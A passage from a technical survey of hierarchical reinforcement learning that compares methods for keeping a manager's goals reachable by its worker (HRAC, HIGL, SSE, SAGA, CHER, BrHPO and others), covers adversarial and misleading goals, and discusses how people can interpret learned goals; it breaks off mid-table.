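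The 2021 follow-up, *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning*, extends the theory to environments with randomness. It defines a *transition mismatch rate*, $\mu_k$, which measures how unreliably an optimal worker reaches nearby goals. With no randomness, $\mu_k$ is 0. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, the bound on the manager's loss simplifies to

$$\frac{\mu_k \, k \, R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

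With $k = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the bound is $50{,}000\,\mu_k$. The largest return the manager could earn is 1,000, so the bound is informative only if $\mu_k$ is below 0.02. Like the bounds on learned goal spaces, it shows which quantities matter but doesn't give a useful guarantee.

### How HRAC learns which goals are near

HRAC does not forbid distant goals. It subtracts a penalty from the manager's objective:

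$$\eta \, \max\left(\frac{d(s, g)}{k} - 1,\; 0\right).$$

With $k = 10$, a goal 25 steps away gets a penalty of $1.5\eta$, and any goal within 10 steps gets none. For the ant at (0, 3), the penalty would be about $2.3\eta$ for the goal along the corridor and about $9.7\eta$ for the goal across the wall.

Calculating the exact transition distance is often as hard as training an optimal worker. HRAC only needs to know whether a goal is within $k$ steps, which it learns as follows:

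1. It divides the maze into 1 × 1 squares and keeps a table with a row and a column for every square the ant has visited.
2. If the ant ever gets from one square to another within $k$ steps, HRAC changes their entry in the table from 0 to 1.
3. An *adjacency network* $\psi$ turns each position into 32 numbers. Training pulls pairs of squares marked 1 to within a distance of 1, and pushes all other pairs at least 1.2 apart.
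4. The manager pays a penalty of $\eta$ times the amount by which the distance between $\psi(\text{current position})$ and $\psi(\text{goal})$ exceeds 1.

The table combines the experience of many versions of the worker, so one fast trip is enough to mark two squares as adjacent. The network is necessary because a table has no gradient, and the manager needs one to learn which way to move a goal to lower the penalty.

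The learned penalty is cruder than its formula implies. Since training only requires distant pairs to be 1.2 apart, the penalty for a goal 25 steps away might be as little as $0.2\eta$. A 0 in the table can also mean that the ant has not yet made the trip quickly enough, so the manager may at first be penalized for goals that a better worker could reach. The ant never visits the inside of a wall, so the table has no entries for those squares and the network has to extrapolate.

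HRAC's guesses about which goals are reachable seem to be good enough. In the follow-up paper's plots of goals from the Ant Maze, HRAC's manager set far fewer goals inside walls than HIRO's. Giving HRAC a perfect table, taken directly from the environment, made little difference to its performance.

### HRAC against HIRO

HRAC, which is newer than HIRO, only matched it in a simple maze with frequent rewards. But HRAC learned faster and ended with better performance on Ant Gather, the Ant Maze, a sparse-reward version of the Ant Maze, and a grid world with a key and a chest. Zhang and colleagues published these results as learning curves averaged over five runs, without final scores. HRAC also outperformed HIRO on the Ant Maze and Ant Fall in the later HLPS experiments, which do have scores.

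The results on Ant Push are less clear. HRAC beat HIRO there in the follow-up paper, but both methods almost always failed in the HLPS experiments. A penalty on distant goals would not help a manager discover that the ant must first walk away from its target.

In one variant of HRAC, the manager received a reward of −1 whenever the network classified its goal as too distant. This did worse than the differentiable penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe the variant as HAC's approach, but HAC applies a penalty of $-H$, and only when the worker misses the goal in a test. The comparison therefore supports using gradients but does not show that HRAC beats HAC. In a separate test, random noise in the ant's position had little effect on HRAC's final performance in Ant Gather and the Ant Maze, although the original theory covers only environments without noise.

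The follow-up paper also reports gains over HIRO on two robot-arm tasks. The robot's actions in those tasks were already gripper movements, so the researchers removed the worker and repeated the manager's output for several steps. The gains therefore show that limiting the range of a movement can help, but not that the method improves cooperation between a manager and a worker.

### Landmarks

HRAC's manager has no reason to prefer one nearby goal over another until it finds some reward. An ant in a large maze can satisfy the constraint perfectly by walking in circles. Kim, Seo and Shin (2021), in *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIGL, which adds a sense of direction:

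1. HIGL picks 20 *landmarks* spread widely over the places the agent has visited, and 20 more from places that are still unfamiliar.
2. It links the landmarks, the current state and the task goal in a graph. The worker's value function estimates the number of steps along each link, and HIGL removes long links because those estimates are unreliable.
3. It finds the shortest path to the task goal and selects the first landmark on it.
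4. It marks a point a set distance from the agent in the direction of that landmark.
5. The manager pays a penalty, based on HRAC's adjacency network, if its goal is more than $k$ steps from the marked point.

If the ant is at (0, 0), the first landmark is at (12, 0) and the set distance is 2, the marked point is (2, 0). Kim and colleagues found that using this point worked better than using the landmark itself, which is often too far away. For the first 60,000 steps of training, HIGL keeps the marked point at the ant's own position because the value function is still too inaccurate to plan with.

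On a sparse-reward Ant Maze half the size of the original in each direction, HIGL succeeded 65.1% of the time after a million steps, and HRAC 17.6%. The gap was smaller when the ant received a reward at every step, which suggests that HIGL's advantage comes mostly from exploration.

The set distance has to suit the maze. If it is too short, the manager keeps choosing goals near the ant and gains little from the landmarks. At a distance of 4, performance fell, which Kim and colleagues attribute to goals beyond the worker's reach. Allowing goals up to 20 steps from the marked point also hurt performance. Because the marked point lies on a straight line towards the landmark, a large distance could also put it inside a wall when the landmark is around a corner.

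HIGL's penalty also doesn't guarantee that goals stay within $k$ steps of the agent, as HRAC was designed to do. If the marked point is 10 steps from the ant and $k = 10$, a goal 20 steps from the ant may incur no penalty. A single distance cannot easily ensure both reachability and progress. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout*, therefore split the penalty into two terms. In their version, ACLG, one term keeps the goal within $k$ steps of the agent and the other pulls it towards the marked point. ACLG did much better than HIGL on a U-shaped ant maze.

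### Ending the episode after a missed goal

Strict Subgoal Execution (SSE), Hwang and colleagues' system that ends an episode when the worker misses a goal, has no fixed goal interval. Its manager can pick any point in the maze. A route planner then finds a path across a grid of waypoints, and the worker walks from one to the next. A goal is reachable in SSE if the worker can complete the whole route, so a goal 200 steps away can be a good choice.

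SSE trains its manager on three kinds of record:

| What happened | Goal in the record | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worker reached the goal | The original goal | Task reward collected on the way | The episode continues |
| The worker missed the goal | The original goal | 0 | The episode ends |
| The worker missed the goal but reached some waypoints | The last waypoint it reached | Task reward collected up to there | The record continues from that waypoint |

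The second kind of record gives unreachable areas a value of zero, and the third preserves what the worker did achieve. The manager learns that unreachable areas are worth nothing and stops choosing them, which Hwang and colleagues describe as the areas dropping out of the candidates over time. SSE has no list of forbidden goals, and in most tasks the manager still picks a random point at least 10% of the time.

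The manager's discount factor is only 0.4, which strongly favors routes with few decisions. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 1. If the worker always succeeds, going straight there is worth 1 and going through one intermediate goal is worth 0.4. If the worker completes the direct route only 30% of the time, that route is worth 0.3, so the manager should choose the intermediate goal as long as both halves of the journey are reliable. The manager can therefore set more distant goals as the worker improves.

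This calculation requires task rewards that are never negative. HIRO's reward in the Ant Maze is minus the distance to the target, so a failure worth 0 would be the best possible outcome, and the manager would learn to choose goals inside walls. SSE would need a different value for failure with such a reward.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that punishing failure can make the manager too cautious, so they add an exploration policy. It chooses equally often among the task goal, the goal the manager currently rates highest and a place the agent has seldom visited. SSE also makes its planner avoid places where the worker often fails. With the usual setting, the planner treats a waypoint in an area with a 40% failure rate as twice as hard to reach, while a failure rate of 20% or less makes no difference. The planner will still go through an area with a high failure rate if there is no other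 route.

SSE reached higher success rates, or learned faster, than seven other systems on nine maze and robot-arm tasks with fixed targets and sparse rewards. HIRO, HRAC and HIGL struggled with these tasks. The most informative comparison is with two stronger graph-based systems, NGTE, which has a manager, and BEAG, which does not:

| Task | SSE | BEAG | NGTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze with a bottleneck: episodes to reach 60% success | 432 | 425 | 726 |
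| Same maze: computing time per episode | 5.9 s | 6.5 s | 12.7 s |
| Ant maze with a key: episodes to reach 60% success | 1,658 | Never | Never |
| Same maze: computing time per episode | 18.1 s | 57.3 s | 119.1 s |

In the bottleneck maze, SSE was no faster than a system without a manager. The manager became important when the ant had to fetch a key before going to the target. In a harder version with two keys, SSE eventually finished the task with just three goals, one for each key and one for the target.

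### Rejecting goals with a learned evaluator

HRAC, HIGL and SSE all change how the manager learns. Zhao and colleagues instead leave the manager, or whatever else generates the targets, unchanged and add a separate network, the *evaluator*, which rejects proposed targets that the agent is unlikely to reach.

The evaluator predicts how many steps the agent will need, using the rule

$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g),$$

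where $s'$ is the next state. $D$ is 0 once the agent reaches the target and infinite if the episode ends without success. If the agent never reaches a target, each update pushes the estimate higher.

The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps rather than a single average. If it gives a 10% chance of arriving after three steps, 30% after four, and 60% after 16 or more, the chance of arriving within five steps is 40%. The same network can handle any goal interval by adding up the probabilities this way. Unlike HRAC's transition distance, the estimate applies to the agent's current policy, so it has to change as the worker improves.

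The choice of training data is crucial because ordinary hindsight leaves out many unreachable targets. Zhao and colleagues took half of the training targets from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes of the same task, and a quarter from the generator itself. Targets from other episodes include real states that the agent can no longer reach, and the generator's targets include pictures that match no state.

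The evaluator was tested on two planning agents, Skipper and LEAP, the method from *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*. LEAP plans a whole chain of targets, so one impossible target can make a bad plan look excellent. After training on 50 small grid worlds, both agents chose fewer impossible targets and did better in new grid worlds with the evaluator than without it. Results are averages over 20 runs, more than in most of this literature. But the worlds in the sword-and-shield game were only 12 × 12 squares, and none of the experiments involved controlling a jointed robot.

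Rejecting a target also leaves the agent without one. It can then get another from the generator or explore at random. Getting another works well if the generator produces varied targets, but a manager like HIRO's, which outputs a single preferred goal, might keep producing small variations of the same bad one.

### What the constraints cost

Each method needs extra computation and can hold the manager back in its own way:

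| Method | Extra parts | How it can hold the manager back | Goals in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRAC | A table of visited squares and a network | Penalises useful goals that are more than $k$ steps away | Positions |
| HIGL | HRAC's parts, landmarks, a novelty network and a route planner | Keeps goals too close if the set distance is short | Positions of the agent and, in one task, an object |
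| SSE | A waypoint grid, a route planner, failure records and an exploration policy | Avoids areas where the worker failed early on | Positions |
| Evaluator | A network and extra calls to the generator | Rejects good targets if its estimates are wrong | Grid-world observations |

For a million training steps on the same hardware, HIGL took 13 hours and HRAC took 6. HIGL took longer mostly because it plans a route at every training step. It does not plan after training, so the finished agent is no slower.

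It is harder to measure how much less ambitious a manager's goals become when they must be reachable. HRAC's theorem shows that near goals are sufficient, but it assumes an optimal worker. HRAC would penalise the distant goals that Director's manager often kept for several intervals. SSE would allow them, because it evaluates a goal by whether the worker reaches it, regardless of how long that takes.

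The biggest practical limit is probably that these methods depend on coordinates. The open floor of the full-size Ant Maze has only 448 squares of 1 × 1, so HRAC's table has about 200,000 entries. If the goals also included the ant's eight joint angles, with ten settings for each, there would be 100 million times as many squares. Zhang and colleagues suggest compressing the observations first but leave this to future work, as Kim and colleagues do for images. One version of SSE replaces the counts of visits and failures with networks, but Hwang and colleagues still tested it on positions in two or three dimensions.

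### Evidence from latent spaces

None of the experiments with HRAC, HIGL or SSE used a learned goal space. SSE would be the hardest to adapt to one, because it picks random points from a goal space with known boundaries. In a latent space, many of those points would match no state, and the waypoints would change meaning whenever the network changed. Zhao and colleagues list Director as a system that could use their evaluator, and they built a version for the related Dreamer agent but lacked the computing power to get results.

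The best evidence that similar ideas can work with latent goals is that G4RL's graph-based rewards improved both HESS and HLPS. However, those results measure task success, not how many goals the worker could reach. *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Latent Landmark Graphs* also moves landmarks into a latent space.

The goal space may have to be stable before managers can be kept to reachable goals, because a record that two latent codes are ten steps apart is useful only while those codes still represent the same states.

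## When do a manager's goals work against the worker?

The manager and worker can have different objectives even when every goal is within reach. In HIRO, the manager learns only from the task reward, and the worker learns only from its distance to the goal. The manager is therefore not penalized when the worker misses a goal but the task still goes well. HRAC's proof that nearby goals can replace distant ones does not cover this case, because it assumes that the worker already follows goals perfectly.

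### Useful goals that are false

In their 2018 theory of goal spaces, Nachum and colleagues describe a goal as "an identifier to a low-level behavior" rather than a place to reach. The manager's return depends only on the behaviour that a goal produces, so if all the goals were shuffled and the worker retrained to match, the manager could still get the same return.

Suppose an ant is at (0, 0), the best place for the task is (5, 0), and the worker always ends up 2 units to the left of its goal. If the manager sets (5, 0), the ant stops at (3, 0). A manager trained on the task reward will therefore learn to set (7, 0), a point the ant won't reach, because this brings the ant to (5, 0). The task succeeds, but HIRO's worker gets a reward of −2 on the last step because it is 2 units from its goal. Under HAC's all-or-nothing reward with a tolerance of 0.5, the worker would have failed.

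HAC's tests would penalise the goal (7, 0), but they would also penalise (5, 0), because the worker misses every goal by the same amount. The worker's training should eventually remove this drift. The ant will then reach (7, 0) when the manager sets that goal, so the manager will have to relearn which goals to set.

Real managers set goals that are much further away. In their 2022 study of HIRO and two other systems, Wang and colleagues measured how far the ant was from each goal at the end of the goal interval. In the Ant Maze, HIRO's ant finished an average of 10.74 units from its goals, yet it solved the maze 54% of the time. The goals must have sent the ant in useful directions even though it didn't end up near them. Luo, Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern when they plotted HIRO's goals in *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies*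 (2024), and concluded that its manager has to set distant goals to guide the worker.

### Goals that exploit a network's errors

Goals like these are sometimes called adversarial, a word with several meanings in this literature. One comes from research on image classifiers, where a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a network badly misclassify it. A search for good goals can accidentally find inputs that cause similar errors, because it favours goals that the network scores too highly.

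The clearest observed case involves a planner rather than a trained manager. In a test reported in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, LEAP's planner searched directly over the pixels of goal images. It found images that scored highly under the value function but showed no recognisable state of the maze, which the paper attributes to the planner "exploiting the value function". Searching over latent codes instead gave recognisable goals and far better performance.

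Chane-Sane and colleagues warn about impossible goals, which they call "adversarial states" and design their system to avoid, but they don't measure the problem. Their high-level policy also never gives the agent a goal to follow, because its goals only guide the training of a single policy.

For manager–worker systems, the best evidence is still the HAC ablation in which managers gave high values to goals their workers could not reach. That ablation shows errors in the manager's critic, but not whether some goals make the worker's network behave erratically. Wang and colleagues, a separate group, argue in the paper that introduced ACLG that unfamiliar or faraway goals do lead to unreliable actions. Their system, GCMR (guided cooperation via model-based rollout), penalizes the worker's value estimates for changing too sharply when its action changes slightly. With a large enough weight, the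 penalty improved final performance in two ant mazes. This fits their argument, but the penalty could also help by making training steadier in general. None of these studies tested the argument directly by searching for the goals that make a trained worker fail worst.

### Goals made hard on purpose

A manager can also be adversarial by design. Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGo*, trained a "teacher" to set goals that a "student" finds difficult but possible. The student earns more for reaching a goal quickly. If it takes $t^+$ steps, the teacher's reward is

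$$r^T = \begin{cases} +\alpha & \text{if } t^+ \ge t^* \\ -\beta & \text{if } t^+ < t^* \text{ or the student never gets there.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $t^*$ rises by one whenever the student has reached ten goals in a row that each took longer than the threshold. The teacher receives a reward of $\alpha$ if the student takes longer than $t^*$ to reach a goal, and a penalty of $\beta$ if the student reaches it sooner or misses it. Campero and colleagues found that $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.3$ worked best. If a goal always takes longer than $t^*$ and the student reaches it with probability $p$, the teacher's average reward is $0.7p - 0.3(1-p)$, or $p - 0.3$. The teacher therefore does better with a hard goal that the student misses 60% of the time, which gives an average reward of $0.1$, than with an easy one that the student always reaches quickly, which gives $-0.3$.

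The teacher's interests conflict with the student's because the student gains by reaching a goal quickly and the teacher gains when the student takes longer. Campero and colleagues saw this conflict during training. Periods in which both did well gave way to periods in which the student became too good and the teacher had to find harder goals. Early goals were nearby squares. Later ones required the student to cross rooms and open doors, and then to move obstacles.

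AMIGo was tested on six tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes whose layout changes every episode. On the three easier tasks, it did about as well as the best exploration methods. On the three harder ones, it scored 0.54, 0.44 and 0.17 out of 1, while the best of six other methods scored 0.23 on the first and 0 on the others. The results varied widely between runs. The third score, 0.17 ± 0.34 over five runs, is consistent with one success and four complete failures.

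AMIGo differs somewhat from a manager–worker system like HIRO, because its teacher sets a goal at the start of an episode and replaces it only when the student reaches it, and the goals serve mainly as practice. Each goal is an $(x, y)$ square whose contents the student must change, for instance by moving there or picking something up. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) extends the method to goals expressed in words. The results show that goals a student often misses can be good for its training, so a high failure rate alone doesn't prove that a manager is doing badly.

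### Adversarial training as a remedy

SAGA (state-conditioned adversarial subgoal generation), the system in Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper, uses an adversary to make goals *easier* to follow. It borrows the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. In SAGA, the manager produces goals, and a second network, the discriminator, compares them with the relabelled goals in HIRO's replay buffer. The discriminator also sees the state, and outputs the probability $D(g \mid s)$ that a goal came from the buffer. The manager then maximises

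$$Q(s, g) - \alpha \log\big(1 - D(g \mid s)\big),$$

where $Q$ is its usual estimate of the task return and $\alpha$ is 0.001. The second term grows as the goals become harder to distinguish from relabelled ones.

The table gives the average distance between the goal and the place the ant reached, followed by the success rate after 5 million steps. The figures are averages over ten runs:

| Task | SAGA | HRAC | HIRO |
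|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 2.79 units, 93% | 3.41 units, 83% | 10.74 units, 54% |
| Ant Maze, sparse reward | 2.13 units, 92% | 4.38 units, 75% | 14.14 units, 29% |
| Ant Push | 2.62 units, 72% | 4.95 units, 6% | 9.38 units, 0% |
| Ant Fall | 2.49 units, 47% | 4.10 units, 11% | 11.40 units, 1% |

HIRO's 14.14 units is suspicious because it did not vary between runs and is exactly the length of the goal (10, 10), the corner of HIRO's usual range. The manager may have been stuck at that corner while the ant hardly moved, though that is hard to reconcile with a 29% success rate.

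SAGA is built on HRAC, so its results reflect both the discriminator and HRAC's limit on distance. When Wang and colleagues added the discriminator to HIRO instead, success on the sparse maze rose from 29% to 72%, but it stayed at zero on Ant Push. Removing the state from the discriminator's input lowered success only slightly in the Ant Maze but from 72% to 58% on Ant Push, probably because a sensible goal there depends on where the ant is in relation to the block.

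HIRO's relabelling looks for the goal that would make the current worker repeat the recorded actions. Wang and colleagues describe the relabelled goals as ones the worker is known to be able to reach, which is not quite accurate. If the drifting worker once walked to (5, 0), and the goal that would make it do so again is (7, 0), the discriminator would learn to accept (7, 0) as a good goal. SAGA therefore teaches the manager to use goals whose effects are familiar, which is Nachum and colleagues' idea of an identifier. Its objective doesn't require the worker to end up at those goals, though the small distances in the table suggest that it usually ended up close to them in these mazes.

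### Rewarding the manager when the worker succeeds

A more direct remedy is to change the manager's objective. Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, treat the manager and worker as two agents that have to cooperate, with the goal as a message from one to the other. Early in training the worker can't carry out any message, so the manager cannot tell whether a goal did badly because it was a poor choice or because the worker was unable to follow it. Their system, CHER (cooperative hierarchical reinforcement learning), gives the manager a share of the worker's return:

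$$\eta_m' = \eta_m + \lambda\, \eta_w.$$

Here $\eta_m$ is the expected task return, $\eta_w$ is the worker's expected intrinsic return, and $\lambda$ sets the degree of cooperation. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary manager. CHER trains the manager by passing gradients from the worker's reward and critic back through the goal. FuN instead blocks the worker's gradients so that goals keep their meaning. CHER's goals are less likely to become arbitrary signals because they are changes in fixed coordinates and the gradients come from a reward for reaching them.

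Kreidieh and colleagues compared CHER with the same hierarchy at $\lambda = 0$, and with HIRO, over ten runs:

| Task | $\lambda$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ant Gather | 0.01 | 4.10 ± 0.18 points, against 3.04 ± 0.54 at $\lambda = 0$ |
| Single-lane highway | 0.02 | 4,546 ± 431, against 3,852 ± 200 at $\lambda = 0$ |
| Ant Maze | 0.005 | No gain on the nearest target; several hundred thousand steps faster than $\lambda = 0$ on harder ones, and about as fast as HIRO |
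| Two-legged robot dribbling a football | 0.01 | Learned the task in half as many steps as HIRO |

In the highway task, the agent controls the acceleration of some of the cars and must smooth out stop-and-go traffic. Only CHER's cars learned to leave gaps that kept waves of braking from spreading. CHER also reduced non-stationarity, since the worker's policy changed less during training. Adding the cooperative term to a modified version of HAC also improved its score on Ant Gather, but not to the level of CHER alone.

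Too much cooperation harms learning. On Ant Gather, a very small $\lambda$ raised the worker's reward without affecting task performance. A moderate value slowed early learning but improved the final results, while a large one slowed learning throughout or stopped it. Kreidieh and colleagues attribute the damage from a large $\lambda$ to the worker's gradient being too strong a signal for the manager. The form of the reward, which is the negative distance to the goal, suggests a more specific reason. Suppose a perfect worker walks steadily to a goal 5 units away in ten steps. Its distances from the goal after each step are 4.5, 4.0 and so on down to 0, so its return is −22.5. If the goal is the ant's current position and the ant stays there, the return is 0. The cooperative term therefore always favours closer goals, and with a large enough $\lambda$ the best goal is the ant's current position.

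Luo and colleagues try to avoid this bias with a ratio. Their system, BrHPO (bidirectional-reachable hierarchical policy optimization), divides the worker's final distance from the goal by its initial distance:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{D(\text{final position}, g)}{D(\text{initial position}, g)}.$$

BrHPO penalises both levels when the ratio of the worker's final distance from the goal to its starting distance is high. A worker that starts 10 units away and ends 3 away scores 0.3, which is better than the 0.4 it would score for starting 5 away and ending 2 away. The manager therefore learns to set goals that the worker can follow, and the worker has an extra incentive to follow them. A goal at the ant's current position still gets a perfect score of 0, by definition. Luo and colleagues found that the manager explored less when they gave its penalty too much weight.

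Across five runs on maze and robot-arm tasks, BrHPO learned faster and reached higher final performance than HIRO, HIGL and CHER, whose results were unstable on the harder mazes. Removing the manager's penalty hurt performance more than removing the worker's, which suggests that bad goals were a bigger problem than workers failing to follow goals. BrHPO's manager and worker also cooperated better on a simulated humanoid with 274-dimensional observations, where HIRO's goals often made the robot lose its balance and fall.

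The paper also gives a theoretical bound on how much a poor ratio can reduce the return, but the bound is too loose to support these results. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal interval of 10 and rewards between −1 and 1, the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 200, but the bound is above 72,000 even when both policies are optimal and the worker reaches every goal.

Neither BrHPO nor CHER would correct the false goal in the drift example. BrHPO would slightly favour it, because a 2-unit miss gives a ratio of 0.29 for (7, 0) and 0.4 for (5, 0). CHER favours shorter goals, so it would shift the manager towards (5, 0), but the ant would then stop at (3, 0), which is worse for the task.

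### Does the task reward protect the worker?

Another approach, used in FuN, leaves the manager unchanged and trains the worker on the task reward as well as its intrinsic reward. Suppose the manager in Ant Gather sets a goal directly behind a bomb. Walking round the bomb lowers the worker's intrinsic reward by 0.4, while hitting it lowers the task reward by 1. A worker trained only on intrinsic reward will walk into the bomb. If the task reward is added with a weight above 0.4, the worker will go round.

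Mixed rewards raised scores in FuN's ablations and on Director's ordinary tasks. But those experiments did not give workers deliberately bad goals, so they don't show that scores rose because mixed rewards protected workers from such goals. The worker may instead have learned parts of the task that its manager's goals were too coarse to express.

GCMR passes task information to the worker less directly. A learned model predicts the state that will follow the worker's next action, and the *manager's* critic estimates how good that state is for the task. The worker is then trained to favour actions that lead to states with high estimates. Wang and colleagues found that this made the final results more stable in two mazes, as long as its weight was small, between 0.00005 and 0.0005. This method seems a weak defence against the errors that HAC's ablation revealed. If the manager set a bad goal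 because its critic overrated a part of the maze, the same critic's estimates will also steer the worker there, a problem that the real task reward does not have.

AMIGo gives the task reward to both levels for a different reason. The teacher needs goals that take a long time to reach, so without the task reward it would have an incentive to lead the student away from the task once the student had become good at it.

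Sharing the task reward with the worker also changes what a goal means. When the worker learns from goals alone, it loses reward for stopping anywhere other than the goal, which pushes it to reach the exact position the manager set. Suppose the drifting worker also earns a task reward of 3 for ending at (5, 0). Given the goal (7, 0), it gets 3 − 2 = 1 for stopping at (5, 0) and 0 for going all the way. The worker now has no reason to correct the drift, and the manager has no reason to stop setting (7, 0), because both can keep earning their maximum reward while the goal remains 2 units from where the worker stops.

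## What can a person learn by reading the goals?

A person can hardly tell where a simulated ant is heading from its eight joint torques, but a goal such as (8, 0) seems to make its next few steps easy to understand. For this reason, Klissarov and colleagues include interpretability among the possible benefits of hierarchical reinforcement learning. People can follow a robot's plan if its steps are "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", and they can correct it at that level. Klissarov and colleagues add that not all hierarchical methods produce behaviour that people can interpret.

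Whether a goal explains behaviour depends on four questions:

1. Can a person display the goal in a form they understand?
2. Does the display show what earns the worker its reward?
3. Does the worker do what the display shows?
4. If someone changes the goal, does the worker's behaviour change as the display would lead them to expect?

A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. The drifting worker that always stops 2 units to the left of its goal doesn't do what the display shows. But if someone moves its goal one unit east, the ant will stop one unit further east, as expected.

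For five systems, the design largely answers the first two questions:

| System | What a person can look at | What earns the worker its reward |
|---|---|---|
| FuN | A later frame of the game that best matches the goal | Movement in the goal's direction through the latent space, plus the game score |
| HIRO | A target pose, or a point on a map | Closeness to the target in location, height, orientation and joint angles |
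| HAC | A box or sphere at the target | Coming within a tolerance of the goal |
| Contrastive goals | A point on a two-dimensional plot | Closeness to that point in the learned space, with two correction terms |
| Director | An image decoded from the goal | Similarity to the goal across 1,024 latent numbers |

### The goals in *Montezuma's Revenge*

FuN's goals are directions in a space whose axes have no labels, so Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for their meaning in what the agent did later. For each step $t$ in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, they took the latent state $s_t$ and the goal $g_t$, and searched the later frames for the best match:

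$$t^* = \arg\max_{t' > t}\; d_{\cos}(s_{t'} - s_t,\; g_t).$$

They then counted how often each frame best matched an earlier goal and plotted the counts as bars. The tall bars were at sensible waypoints on the way to the key, which gives the agent its first reward. Two of these waypoints roughly matched the ladder and the key, which other researchers had picked by hand as goals for an earlier system.

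The plot is suggestive, but it can't show whether the worker follows its goals. Each goal is matched to the best-fitting frame among those the agent reached, so even a goal that the worker ignored would get a match, however poor. For example, if the goal is (1, 0) and the later latent changes are (−1, 3), (0, 2) and (1, 5), the best match is (1, 5), with a cosine of 0.20, although it points 79° away from the goal.

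Even a manager that always sets the same goal could produce a tall bar. Suppose the goal is always (1, 0) and the latent state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), (2, −1) and finally (20, 0). The last frame is the best match for all three earlier states, with a cosine above 0.99 each time. The search favors frames that are far away in latent space because small sideways differences hardly change the angle over a long distance, yet FuN's goals apply to only the next ten steps. Repeating the search with random or constant goals would show how tall the bars can get without a competent manager.

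### Holding a goal fixed

Vezhnevets and colleagues also set the worker's goals themselves in some experiments. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, they recorded the manager's goals during play, then gave the worker a single recorded goal for a whole episode. For each goal they tested, they averaged the submarine's image over all the frames to get a heat map of where it had been. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas or produced different manoeuvres, and one made it surface for air. In the water maze, they gave the worker random goals, held each one for 200 steps, and plotted the resulting paths.

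These runs are better evidence than the bar plot because the experimenters set the goal and then observed what the worker did. They show that goals can change behaviour, but not that a person could have predicted the change. The description "swim up for air" came from watching the submarine, since nothing in the vector suggests it. A stricter test would give the worker the same goal in new situations and count how often the submarine surfaced.

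Holding a goal fixed may also exaggerate its effect. FuN's worker receives the sum of the last eleven goals, each of length 1. The sum has length 11 if the goals are identical, but only about 3.3 if they point in unrelated directions. The worker's action scores grow in proportion to this length, so a constant goal could steer the worker about three times as strongly as a rapidly changing one. The difference would be smaller if the manager's successive goals are already similar in ordinary play.

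The result is further complicated because the worker also learns from the game score, so it may have learned when to surface for oxygen without much help from the manager.

### Poses, points and boxes

HIRO's goals are easier to display. A person could add the requested change to the ant's current state and draw the result as a second, transparent ant, or mark only its position on a map. But the drawing would often not match where the ant went, since HIRO's ant finished far from its goals on average in Wang and colleagues' tests.

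An inaccurate goal can still be useful to an observer if its effect is consistent. If a point inside the north wall reliably sends the ant east, an observer can learn that rule by watching enough episodes. But the observer would be learning it from the ant's behaviour, much as Vezhnevets and colleagues did with FuN's vectors, and the rule may stop holding as the worker improves. Coordinates have the advantage of giving the observer a reasonable first guess at the goal's effect. The observer could check that guess by turning the goal by 90° and measuring how far the ant's path turns.

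Levy and colleagues draw the goals of several levels at once. In their picture of an ant crossing rooms, a yellow box marks the task goal, a green box marks the top level's goal for the middle level, and a purple box marks the middle level's goal for the bottom one. An observer can see where the ant should go next and where it should go after that.

In HAC's formal description, however, each goal is a whole state that includes joint positions and velocities, which a plain box can't show. Hafner and colleagues write that HAC relied on goal spaces that people designed by hand for each task. If so, the boxes may show nearly everything the worker has to achieve, but they are readable because a designer chose readable coordinates.

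HAC's subgoal tests measure whether its workers reach the subgoals drawn as boxes. Levy and colleagues use the results for training, but an observer could also use a log of successes and failures in each part of the maze to judge which boxes to trust. The log would be useful because a goal can look sensible in the drawing even when it is far beyond the worker's abilities, and Levy and colleagues warn that distant goals "may cause the agent to act erratically".

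### Finding out what a learned space represents

A person can read a two-dimensional latent goal as a point on a map after working out what the map represents. Nachum and colleagues passed the observations from a trip through the Ant Maze through their contrastive network and plotted the outputs, coloured from black at the start of the episode to yellow at the end. The points traced the ⊃ shape of the corridor. An observer could use this plot to find roughly which part of the maze a goal such as (1.3, −0.7) refers to.

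The same reading would be wrong in another of their tasks, where the ant has to push a small block through a ⊃-shaped corridor. The observation includes the $x$ and $y$ coordinates of both the ant and the block, and either pair would make a good goal space. To find out which pair the network had learned, Nachum and colleagues took a successful run and changed either the ant's coordinates or the block's at four moments. They then plotted the altered observations in the latent space.

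The learned space responded much more to the block than to the ant, although early in the episode it responded to a mixture of both. An observer familiar with the other mazes would probably have read the goals as places for the ant to go, but the worker's reward depended mostly on the block.

The mixture also means that one goal can describe several situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent coordinate equals 0.8 times the block's position plus 0.2 times the ant's. A goal of 4 would fit both a block at 5 with the ant at 0 and a block at 4 with the ant at 4. An observer could not tell from the plot which to expect.

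This test shows what the goal space measures, and therefore what the worker is rewarded for. It does not change the manager's goals or check whether the worker reaches them. Its results may also go out of date during training if the latent space shifts, as it did in the HESS experiments that left out the stability penalty.

### Director's decoded images

Director has a more general way to display its goals, because the decoder in its world model can turn any latent goal into an image. Hafner and colleagues compared these images with what happened in four domains:

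| Domain | What the decoded goals showed | What the worker did |
|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | A purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the reward object, then the brown wall behind it | Walked through the maze and stepped onto the object |
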